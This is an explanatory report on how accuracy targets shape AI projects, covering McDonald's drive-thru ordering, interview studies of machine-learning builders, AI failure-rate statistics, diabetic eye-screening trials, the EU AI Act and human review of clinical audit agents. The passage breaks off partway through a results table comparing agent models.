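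The company describes Archy as more than 90% accurate. Reid reports in *McDonald's Gives Google-Powered AI Drive-Thru a Second Chance* that Archy completes 90% of orders without human intervention and has handled more than a million transactions. The two 90% figures may be separate measurements, or the same one mislabelled. A million orders give a very precise average, but if they come from only five restaurants, they provide little evidence of how Archy will handle the accents and habits of customers at the other 13,600. If "90% accurate" refers to the same quantity as the reported target from the IBM trial, McDonald's is preparing to install a system nationwide that might not have met that target.

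## How accuracy demands end projects

McDonald's never said whether it ended its trial with IBM because of a missed accuracy target, and companies rarely explain why they cancel AI projects. Researchers have learned more by interviewing the people who build these systems. Their studies contain plenty of evidence that clients and managers demand more accuracy than builders think possible, but much less evidence of how often those demands end a project.

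### What clients and managers ask for

Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people who worked on machine-learning products at 28 organisations, from startups to large technology companies. The requirements model builders received mostly concerned some form of accuracy, often along with rules on data security and privacy. Few builders had a limit on response time, and only two had a fairness requirement. Some teams received a dataset and an instruction to predict something with high accuracy, but no information about the product the model was for.

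Builders often thought the demands were unrealistic. One described a project manager who wanted to claim that a model would have no false positives. The only sure way to avoid false positives is to flag nothing, which would make the model useless.

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later combined 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,700 participants. In 17 of the studies, builders complained that customers, managers or colleagues expected too much, such as no false positives or an accuracy that the data and budget could not support. In 17, builders found it hard to translate business goals into a metric for the model. Ten studies reported both problems. Builders also struggled to decide what accuracy would be good enough. The 50 studies include the 2021 interviews, and the counts measure how many studies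 reported a problem, not how many projects had it.

In *Zeno* (2023), Cabrera, Fu and colleagues asked 18 practitioners how they test their models. All 18 worked to improve overall scores such as accuracy or F1, and 14 had trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and others outside the technical team. One said that managers often made decisions based only on a high F1 score, although different clients needed different balances of precision and recall.

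Nearly all of this evidence comes from the builders. Nahar and Lewis spoke to five managers and no clients. Builders who miss a target have a reason to call it unrealistic, even if the client had good grounds for setting it.

### From a promised figure to a cancelled project

The interviews suggest a sequence of events by which an accuracy demand could end a project.

1. Someone promises a figure before the builders have seen the data. One team in Nahar and Lewis's study received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows. Even if a model got all 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93%, so those data could not confirm a 95% target.
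2. The team works on the score. Bojinov (2023), in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, writes that data scientists often go on collecting data and training models until they reach the desired accuracy or the company drops the project.
3. Each further point of accuracy costs more than the one before, and the team can't predict how much more. Nineteen of Nahar and Lewis's 45 interviewees said that this kind of uncertainty made it hard to estimate how long the work would take.
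4. Time or money runs out and the pilot misses the figure. Three of the interviewees described releasing models they considered below par when this happened, and one described postponing or cancelling deployments.
5. Nobody has measured what the system would be worth at the lower score. In Bojinov's account, a live test of business value comes after development, so a project that a company drops for low accuracy never reaches that test. The manager who decides its fate knows only that it missed the target.

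No study has followed a project through the whole sequence. The evidence for cancellation is the weakest because it comes from a single interviewee, whose team had run out of time. Missing an accuracy target doesn't always end a project. The churn team at DeepNetwork kept working even though its models' scores disappointed the business.

The people who make the promise may also be wrong about what the data contain. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and other small companies. Managers at one shopping company were sure that customers looked first at wedding dresses, then honeymoons, then things for children, and wanted a model to predict when someone was starting on that path. The team could not find the pattern in the data and suspected that it was less common than the managers believed. Four interviewees saw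 strong intuitions among managers or clients as a warning sign. One, at a consulting firm, turned down contracts when the client understood too little about data.

A target can also become harder to meet without anyone deciding to raise it. A chatbot engineer told Cabrera and colleagues that the team had accumulated so many tests that requiring fewer than five failures made it "super hard to make progress". Allowing at most four failures requires 96% accuracy on 100 tests and 99.6% on 1,000.

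Raising a model's accuracy score can harm the business. In Kahn (2022), *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed*, Arijit Sengupta, who runs the AI software company Aible, describes a model that predicts likely buyers. Its score can improve if it selects only the most obvious ones. If the company then contacts only those people and trains the next model on the ones who buy, its pool of customers shrinks each time. Sengupta offers this as a warning rather than a measured case, and he sells a product meant to prevent the problem.

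### Why the last points of accuracy cost most

As with Booking.com's family model, later improvements are worth less because fewer errors remain. They usually also cost more, because the remaining cases are the unusual ones.

The table below illustrates this with invented figures. A company pays $1 for each example it labels to train a model. With 1,000 examples the model reaches 80% accuracy, and halving the error rate takes four times as many examples. Each percentage point of error costs the company $1,000 over the life of the system.

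| Accuracy | Labelled examples | Cost of labelling | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | $16,000 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 97.5% | 64,000 | $64,000 | $2,500 | $66,500 |

Total cost is lowest at just under 91% accuracy. A 95% target leaves the company no better off than stopping at 80%. If staff can do the task by hand for $18,000, including the cost of their own mistakes, the system is worth building at 90% but not at 95%. A team told to reach 95% could correctly report that the project doesn't pay, and the company would lose a system that would have saved it $4,000.

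If each percentage point of errors cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the best accuracy would be about 96%, and a 95% target would be close to right.

Real costs can rise much faster than in this example. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) estimated from the history of image recognition that halving the error rate takes more than 500 times as much computing. Research teams trying to set records may pay for that, but most companies can't. The director of engineering at a pet-care startup told Hopkins and Booth that the company couldn't afford to train several models on the same data and keep the best one, as large technology firms commonly do. Of the organisations in Hopkins and Booth's study, only the one most like a large technology firm did this.

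Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often it is worth paying for the accuracy a task requires. They asked workers familiar with various visual tasks how well a computer vision system would have to perform, modelled the cost of building such a system, and compared that cost with the wages the system would replace. At the costs of the time, businesses would gain from automating only 23% of the work, measured by wages, that computer vision could in principle do.

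"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients are fresh. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. The bakery is too small to justify that cost, but a chain with a thousand bakers could spread it over savings of nearly $3 million a year.

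Because the study takes the performance that workers asked for as given, it doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks would be worth automating with a cheaper, less accurate system. Costs have also fallen since the study, because general-purpose models now handle many visual tasks with little or no extra training. Better tools can also make accuracy targets easier to reach. Bojinov reports a 2022 experiment in which giving data scientists tools that automated parts of their work improved the final model's accuracy by 30%. A target that was too expensive two years ago may be affordable now, which is a reason to review targets regularly.

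### How much error users accept

Some managers set a high target because they expect users to reject anything less. Two experiments suggest that users' tolerance depends on the kind of error and on their expectations, so that no single score predicts it well.

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, developed a survey to measure "acceptability of accuracy". Respondents read a description of an application and how often it would make each kind of error, then say whether they would find that acceptable. Their answers were related to precision and recall, but the relative weight they gave the two varied by application, whereas F1 always weights them equally. Two applications with an F1 of 0.85 could therefore differ in how acceptable people find them. Kay and colleagues also argue that a model with a seemingly low score can make a very usable product if it gives people the right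 feedback.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested two versions of an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. Both were only 50% accurate, but one gave fewer false alarms and the other missed fewer requests. People rated the version with fewer misses as more accurate and were more willing to accept it, probably because ignoring a wrong suggestion takes a moment, while a missed request means reading the email and scheduling the meeting by hand. For another application, such as an alarm that calls the police, the preference could easily be the reverse.

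The same study tested several ways of preparing people for an assistant's mistakes before they used it, such as telling them its accuracy or letting them adjust how readily it made suggestions. These raised acceptance although the model was no better. However, both experiments measured what people said about a system, usually after little or no use. Neither measured whether people would still use it months later, or what it would be worth to a company.

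Users also bring expectations from other products. Two language-learning startups told Hopkins and Booth that their users wanted translation at least as good as Google Translate's. Neither company had the data or money to match it, so both reduced what their products tried to do, at the risk of losing users. In 2025 generative AI created a similar problem inside companies. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab, describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. The lawyer preferred to draft with ChatGPT because it gave better results, even though the supplier said its tool used the same underlying technology. In both cases users compared the product with the best one they knew, rather than with a fixed score.

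### What the failure rates count

Articles about accuracy targets often cite the high failure rate of AI projects. The US think tank RAND published the most widely quoted figure in its 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, writing that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. The figure didn't come from the report's interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers, which covered why projects fail, not how many do. Bojinov had already cited "some estimates" of up to 80% in 2023, with nearly the same comparison.

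Other figures measure different things. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn lists several in the 2022 article and in Kahn (2025), *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Estimates repeated by RAND and Bojinov | Projects that fail, in others' estimates |
| 83% to 92% | Surveys cited by Kahn in 2022 | Business leaders' own view of the failure rate |
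| 88% | Capgemini (2023), cited by Kahn | Pilots that never reached production |
| 42% | S&P Global (2025), cited by Kahn | Generative AI pilots that companies abandoned |
| 95% | Challapally and colleagues | Organisations without a successful custom generative AI tool |

Articles describe the 42% figure differently. The trade publication CIO Dive called it the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects, which is a different quantity. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 people in late 2024.

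The most influential figure was a 95% failure rate for custom generative AI tools, which contributed to a fall in technology shares in August 2025. Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. They counted the other 95% as failures, but as Wiblin (2026) points out, 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

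Even that quarter is very uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With three successes in ten, the true rate could be from about 11% to 60%. Success was also a matter of opinion. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that broke even would have counted as a failure. Wiblin adds that everyone who wrote the report was developing or selling the kind of AI agent software it recommends.

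Neither RAND nor NANDA names accuracy targets as a cause of failure. RAND's interviewees most often blamed misunderstandings about a project's purpose. They also described leaders whose expectations came from sales pitches and impressive demonstrations, according to *AI Apocalypse*, an article that quotes the RAND report. One interviewee said that models were often "delivered as 50 percent of what they could have been" because priorities had changed. In an example quoted by IP Carrier (2024), a company that needs the price with the best profit margin asks for a model to set prices, and gets one that finds the price at which most items sell. That model could meet any accuracy target and still lose money.

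In NANDA's survey, the most common barrier to wider use was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concern about the quality of the models' output. Some of those concerns may have come from a missed accuracy target, but the survey measured how often people met each problem, not which problem ended a pilot. The most relevant finding is that successful buyers judged tools by business results instead of software benchmarks, though those buyers may also have been better run in other ways. Judging by business results isn't always easy. The report quotes a procurement executive who couldn't see how to put a figure on the value of a tool that only helped a team work faster.

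Another 2025 survey, *Accountable Acceleration* by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, had much more favourable results. About three-quarters of the US business leaders surveyed said their use of generative AI was bringing positive returns. Leaders who have chosen to spend money on AI have a reason to say so, just as NANDA had a reason to find that existing tools were failing.

More recent accounts mostly attribute failure to something other than the model. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026), from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research and analytics, describes a lender whose new model for predicting defaults beat the old ones on every measure that mattered. The lender never used it because the actuaries objected, security rules blocked the shared computing environment and the model's executive backer left. A retailer's project to personalise its marketing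 stalled because the executives couldn't agree on what personalisation meant, so nobody could test whether it worked. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* presents research by Evan Shellshear and Doug Gray, who found that poor data science did not cause most failures. Real World Data Science's *Why 95% Of AI Projects Fail and How to Change the Odds* (2026) points to coordination between teams.

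Unclear goals might also lead to arbitrary accuracy targets, because a company that hasn't agreed on what a system is for can't calculate its break-even accuracy. This plausibly links the interviews to the failure rates, but none of these studies tested it.

### When stopping is the right decision

Cancelling a pilot isn't necessarily a mistake. Samir Sharma, a data analytics specialist, argues that pilots exist to "kill bad ideas early", and that a high failure rate at this stage means a company is learning cheaply. On this view, the greater danger is a pilot that succeeds and then stalls or delivers no value.

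Some projects also attempt something AI can't yet do. RAND lists immature technology among the causes of failure and warns that even the most advanced models can't automate some difficult tasks. Errors with severe consequences can also justify a demanding target, as in the drive-through example. Bojinov's example is the diagnosis of a serious illness, where a mistake could do so much harm that a doctor should make the final decision.

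An accuracy target can stop a project that was worth launching or let through one that wasn't. To judge whether accuracy targets do more harm than good, we would need to know what the stopped projects would have been worth, which companies rarely estimate. Sharma's argument is strongest when the company loses little by stopping and the team has little reason to expect improvement, and weaker when the company has already paid for most of the work.

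In the labelled data example, suppose staff can do the task by hand for $12,000 instead of $18,000. Every total in the table is higher than that, so the company should not have started the project. But once it has spent $4,000 on labelling and reached 90%, the only remaining cost is $10,000 in errors, which is less than $12,000, so it should launch the system. With a 95% target, it would either cancel the project or spend another $12,000 to prevent $5,000 worth of errors.

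## A fixed accuracy target in diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. Software that reads photographs of the eye during an ordinary clinic visit could find many of the undetected cases, but it could also miss the disease in someone who then goes blind. That risk makes eye screening one of the strongest cases for a fixed accuracy target.

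### The trial of IDx-DR

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. The main evidence was a trial of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care clinics, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). None of the participants had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours' training. Expert photographers then took a fuller set, and readers at a specialist centre graded those images without seeing the system's results. Their grades served as the correct answers.

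IDx-DR was meant to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend assessment by an eye doctor. Before the trial, the researchers discussed with the FDA a minimum for sensitivity (recall) and another for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.

| | Minimum | Result | 95% interval | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 173 of 198 flagged |
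| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 556 of 621 cleared |

The results come from a statistical model and differ slightly from the raw percentages (87.4% and 89.5%). The specificity figure corrects for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through to get enough cases.

Requiring both scores rules out software that simply clears everyone, which would have been 76% accurate in this trial.

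The system narrowly passed the sensitivity minimum. Five more misses would have put the raw share of cases it caught below 85%. The formal statistical test was also less strict than the minimums suggest, because the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did. Ruling out a sensitivity below 85% by the same test would have required the system to catch about 179 of the 198 cases, or 90%. There is therefore a real possibility that the true sensitivity is a little under 85%.

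### Why a minimum makes sense here

Nobody checks the system's answer. A patient it clears goes home with advice to repeat the test in a year, while a patient it wrongly flags visits an eye doctor, who will see that no treatment is needed. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as the safety measure. Most of the system's misses were among the less urgent cases. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. When the experts also used a scan that measures swelling in the retina, they identified 51 such patients, and the system caught 47 of them.

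The minimum was also demanding by human standards. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye doctors examining patients directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

Fixing the figures in advance was also useful because IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it until the end, so nobody could adjust the decision threshold after seeing the results. Testing in real clinics also mattered, because an almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images, about ten points higher than in the trial.

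The reason for setting the minimum at 85%, and not 80% or 90%, is less clear. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the figures to regulatory requirements and expected enrolment, and do not derive them from the harm that a missed case does. Minimums also vary between systems. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* (2022), a third-party summary of an FDA file, lists minimums of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity for AEYE-DS, a rival system for the same task. If the listing is right, IDx-DR had to catch a larger share of cases than AEYE-DS but was allowed more false alarms. AEYE-DS scored 93% and 91%, so it would have met either set of minimums. Its maker has since reported on three such trials, with more than 1,200 patients in all, in Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

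### Patients whose images the system can't read

The trial's scores cover only the 819 patients who had both an expert grade and an answer from the system. The experts graded another 33 patients whose photographs the system rejected as too poor to read. Ten of these patients had the disease. How including the 33 would affect the scores depends on what a clinic does with patients whose photographs are rejected.

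| Patients with unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Sent home as if healthy | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Sent to an eye doctor | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If the clinic sends them home, the system's overall sensitivity falls below the 85% minimum. If it refers them all, both scores meet their minimums, but 23 more healthy people make an unnecessary visit. Another 40 patients had no expert grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

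Leaving patients out also changes which patients the score applies to. Nearly half of those left out had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those included. A clinic with many older patients should expect more rejected photographs than the trial had.

Google faced this problem on a larger scale in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's system could return one in less than ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported a test of the system on stored Thai images. The system caught 96.8% of cases that were moderate or worse, while the regional staff who normally graded images caught 73.4%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against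 98.0%. The scores again left out unreadable images, which were the 15% of 29,943 that the staff, the system or both had judged unreadable.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) gives the main figures. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse at a clinic with a slow connection said the staff had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

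The rejections frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease in the photographs, though the nurses were not necessarily right. In the earlier test, expert judges reviewed a sample of images on which the staff and the system disagreed about readability, and sided with the system 71% of the time. But a rejected image counts as neither right nor wrong, so a strict rule about image quality protects the accuracy score while leaving patients worse off.

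The score can leave out a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people come for screening and 100 have the disease. The system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on the images it reads, but it can't read the images of 210 people, all of whom the clinic refers.

| | With the disease | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred because the system flagged them | 75 | 36 | 111 |
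| Referred because their images were unreadable | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Sent home | 4 | 675 | 679 |

The clinic makes 225 unnecessary referrals, and 189 come from unreadable images. Raising specificity to 100% would prevent only the other 36. Better lighting or a second look at the rejected images would help far more. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images, along with the patient's records, before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

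*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. For sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7% and a sensitivity of 91.4%. Specialists re-read every image as a safeguard, with a sensitivity of 84.8%. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as suspected retinopathy. The accuracy score does not show how many of those 2,412 people needed a referral.

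### More patients per hour in Bangladesh

One business metric for a hospital is how many patients its specialists can handle. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, at an eye hospital in Bangladesh with far more patients than it could see. They randomly assigned 105 clinic days. On 51 days, eligible patients whom IDx-DR cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, everyone saw a specialist regardless of the system's result.

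On the AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on the other days. Across all patients, including those without diabetes, the increase was about 20%.

The specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour both on the AI days (858 patients in 763 hours) and on the other days (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain came from the 331 patients who did not need a specialist because the system had cleared them.

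Productivity on its own would therefore be a dangerous target. A missed case counts as a completed visit, just as a correctly cleared patient does, so a system that cleared everyone would have had the highest productivity. The trial's definition of productivity guards against this by requiring care at least as good as a human expert's. A minimum sensitivity can also guard against it, and the system's sensitivity in this trial was 93.9% compared with a human grader. As a further precaution, the researchers advised patients the system cleared to have a general eye examination in three months instead of a year.

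The clinic completed more visits on AI days but did not schedule more treatment. It scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day on AI days and 0.70 on other days, a difference that chance could easily explain. The hospital had an unlimited queue to fill the places the system freed. In a clinic that works by appointment, the gain in visits would depend on whether staff booked more patients. Only three specialists took part, and some researchers, including Abramoff, had ties to the company that sells the system.

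### Getting patients to an eye doctor

Detecting diabetic eye disease doesn't help a patient who never sees an eye doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which followed 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Half had an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic, and the others got a referral to an eye doctor and an explanation of why it mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye exam, while 18 of 82 in the other group (22%) did so within six months.

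The system flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those 25 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, the system had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 78.9%, which imply 10 real cases and 15 false alarms. That specificity is below the 82.5% minimum that IDx-DR had to meet for adults, so a regulator applying the same rule to young people could have rejected a system that raised the examination rate from 22% to 100%. But the specificity estimate rests on only 71 healthy patients, and the FDA had not cleared the system for people this young.

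Accuracy is only one of the things that determine how many patients reach a doctor. If the clinic tests everyone and the system can read every image,

share of people with the disease who reach an eye doctor = sensitivity × share of flagged patients who go.

The table applies this to several systems. It assumes that 64% of flagged patients go for follow-up, as in ACCESS, and that 22% of patients with an unreadable image and only a general referral do.

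| | Images read | Sensitivity | Reach an eye doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral without AI | – | – | 22% |
| System A | 100% | 87% | 56% |
| System B | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| System C | 80% | 95% | 53% |
| System D | 80% | 100% | 56% |

System D never misses a case in an image it can read, but it gets no more patients to a doctor than System A. If 80% of flagged patients went to the doctor instead of 64%, System A would get 70% of cases seen, a larger gain than any increase in its sensitivity could bring.

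*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Rwanda that tested the effect of follow-up without changing the accuracy. The same AI selected everyone who needed a referral, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to get the result immediately or wait three to five days for a human grader's report. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

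Leigh and colleagues combined that trial with five other studies and found patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Some of the programmes also phoned patients or sent text reminders. Two studies compared people who had a known problem with people who had only a routine referral, and so less reason to go. The share of unreadable images ranged from none to 58.3%. The highest was in a Thai study that did not use eye drops to widen patients' pupils in its first months. The studies measured attendance, so they do not show how many patients kept their sight. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) lists image quality and the capacity to see referred patients as remaining constraints.

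### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The maker must declare the level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no universal figure, and one would make little sense in a law that covers both medical devices and software for sorting job applications.

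The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products generally include medical devices.

The US rule for eye-screening software also requires evidence of accuracy without setting one target for every system. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, it requires clinical data on sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct). IDx-DR's precision was 73% in its own trial but about 40% in ACCESS.

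Hospitals should not assume that a declared score will hold for their own patients. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* describes a test of algorithms from five companies on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The algorithms did not perform as well as the companies claimed. A declaration would also be more useful if it included the share of images the system can't read, which Article 15 does not mention.

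### When a minimum is justified

Missed retinopathy harms the patient, who usually did not choose the screening system and can't judge how good it is. A restaurant chain, by contrast, pays for most of its own wrong orders and can decide how many it will tolerate. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses, an unusual arrangement that gives the company a reason to avoid errors. But compensation can't restore a patient's sight, so there is still a case for an outside body to set a minimum accuracy.

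The case for high sensitivity is weaker if someone checks the results. In the Thai study, specialists re-read every image and could catch some of the system's misses, so a lower sensitivity might have been acceptable. No specialist re-reads the images of patients whom IDx-DR clears.

A minimum should also reflect what happens with and without the system. The ACCESS results allow a rough calculation of the break-even sensitivity, above which a system that tests everyone gets more people with the disease to an eye doctor than using no AI would. If 22% of patients go to an eye doctor without AI and 64% of flagged patients go with it, the break-even sensitivity is 34% (22/64). If half of patients would go without AI, which is closer to the figure for American adults, it is 78%.

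Both figures are below 85%, but there is a good reason to set the minimum above the break-even point. A patient who skips an eye examination knows that nobody has looked, whereas a patient whom the system wrongly clears may believe their eyes are healthy and cancel an examination that would have found the disease. This harm is not in the formula and the trials did not measure it, but it could justify a minimum of 85%. A minimum of 95% would be harder to defend because it would have excluded IDx-DR. At the attendance rates in ACCESS, a system with IDx-DR's sensitivity would get 56% of people with the disease to an eye doctor instead of 22%.

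## Meeting a reliability target with human review in clinical audits

The minimum sensitivity for IDx-DR applied to the software alone, but many organisations have people check an AI system's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. About 74% of them rely mainly on human evaluation. An organisation that relies on human review can set a target for the people and the AI together, then work out how much checking it needs to meet that target.

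### The accuracy of an agent and its reviewers together

Suppose an agent handles every case first and a person then reviews some of them. The reliability of the whole arrangement, meaning the share of cases that end up right, is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the organisation accepts unchecked, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The review rate is 1 − c.

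Suppose an agent is right in 80% of cases, human reviewers are right in 98%, and the target is 95%. The agent alone misses the target by 15 points. But suppose it also gives a confidence score for each answer, and it is right in 95% of the 60% of cases where its confidence is highest. If people review the other 40%, reliability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 96.2%, which meets the target.

If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, only 80% of the cases the organisation accepts without review will be right, however it chooses them. Reliability then reaches 95% only if people review about 83% of cases. To reach 95% with a 40% review rate, such an agent would have to be 93% accurate.

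Sending a case to a human reviewer raises the chance of a right answer by the reviewer's accuracy, h, minus the chance that the agent was already right. In the example, the agent is right in only 57.5% of its low-confidence cases, so reviewing one adds about 40 percentage points. Reviewing a high-confidence case adds 3 points.

Suppose the agent costs $2 a case and a review costs $30, the same as doing the audit by hand. Auditing 1,000 cases by hand then costs $30,000. With the agent, the total is $14,000 if its confidence scores are useful and about $27,000 if they are useless, although it is 80% accurate in both cases.

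Reliability depends as much on the reviewers' accuracy as on the agent's. If reviewers are right in 95% of cases instead of 98%, the 40% review rate gives an overall reliability of exactly 95%. If they are right in 90%, overall reliability is 93%, and reviewing more cases would lower it because the agent's confident answers are more accurate than the reviewers'.

### How READY sets a review rate

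Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *READY or Not* to compare 16 agent systems that audit patient records. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI agents for healthcare and continuous evaluation of such agents, so the company gains if buyers conclude that an ordinary benchmark score isn't enough.

The 750 audits come from a benchmark described in the same group's companion paper, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 25 audit scenarios, and the group applied them to anonymised hospital records. In one scenario, the agent has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's usual level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and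 apply the clinical criteria. It then answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

Several AI models produced the study's reference answers, and a board of clinicians reviewed only a subset of cases to calibrate them. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those answers, and the best system scored 76.1%.

The READY method has four steps:

1. Each agent audits all 750 cases and states its confidence in each verdict as a percentage.
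2. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half they try different confidence thresholds. The organisation would accept verdicts at or above the threshold, and a person would review the rest.
3. They choose the threshold with the lowest cost, which here means the fewest reviews, that beats the target by 5 points. For a 76% target, the estimated reliability must be at least 81%.
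4. They fix that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is still at or above the target.

Because the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it, the researchers could try every threshold on saved answers.

Step 3 includes a 5-point margin because a threshold chosen on one set of cases often does worse on another. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 targets with each of the 16 agents. Of the chosen thresholds, 46% passed on the unseen cases without the margin and 95% passed with it.

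The researchers assumed that reviewers would correctly judge 90% of the cases that the method assigned to a person, but no clinician reviewed any of those cases.

### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

On the first half of the cases, none of the 16 agents reached 76% accuracy on its own. With human review, 15 met a 76% target on the second half, although one did so only by sending every case to a person. The table shows seven of the agents.

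| Agent | Accuracy alone (first half) | Review rate | Estimated reliability | Lower end of interval | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |
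| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
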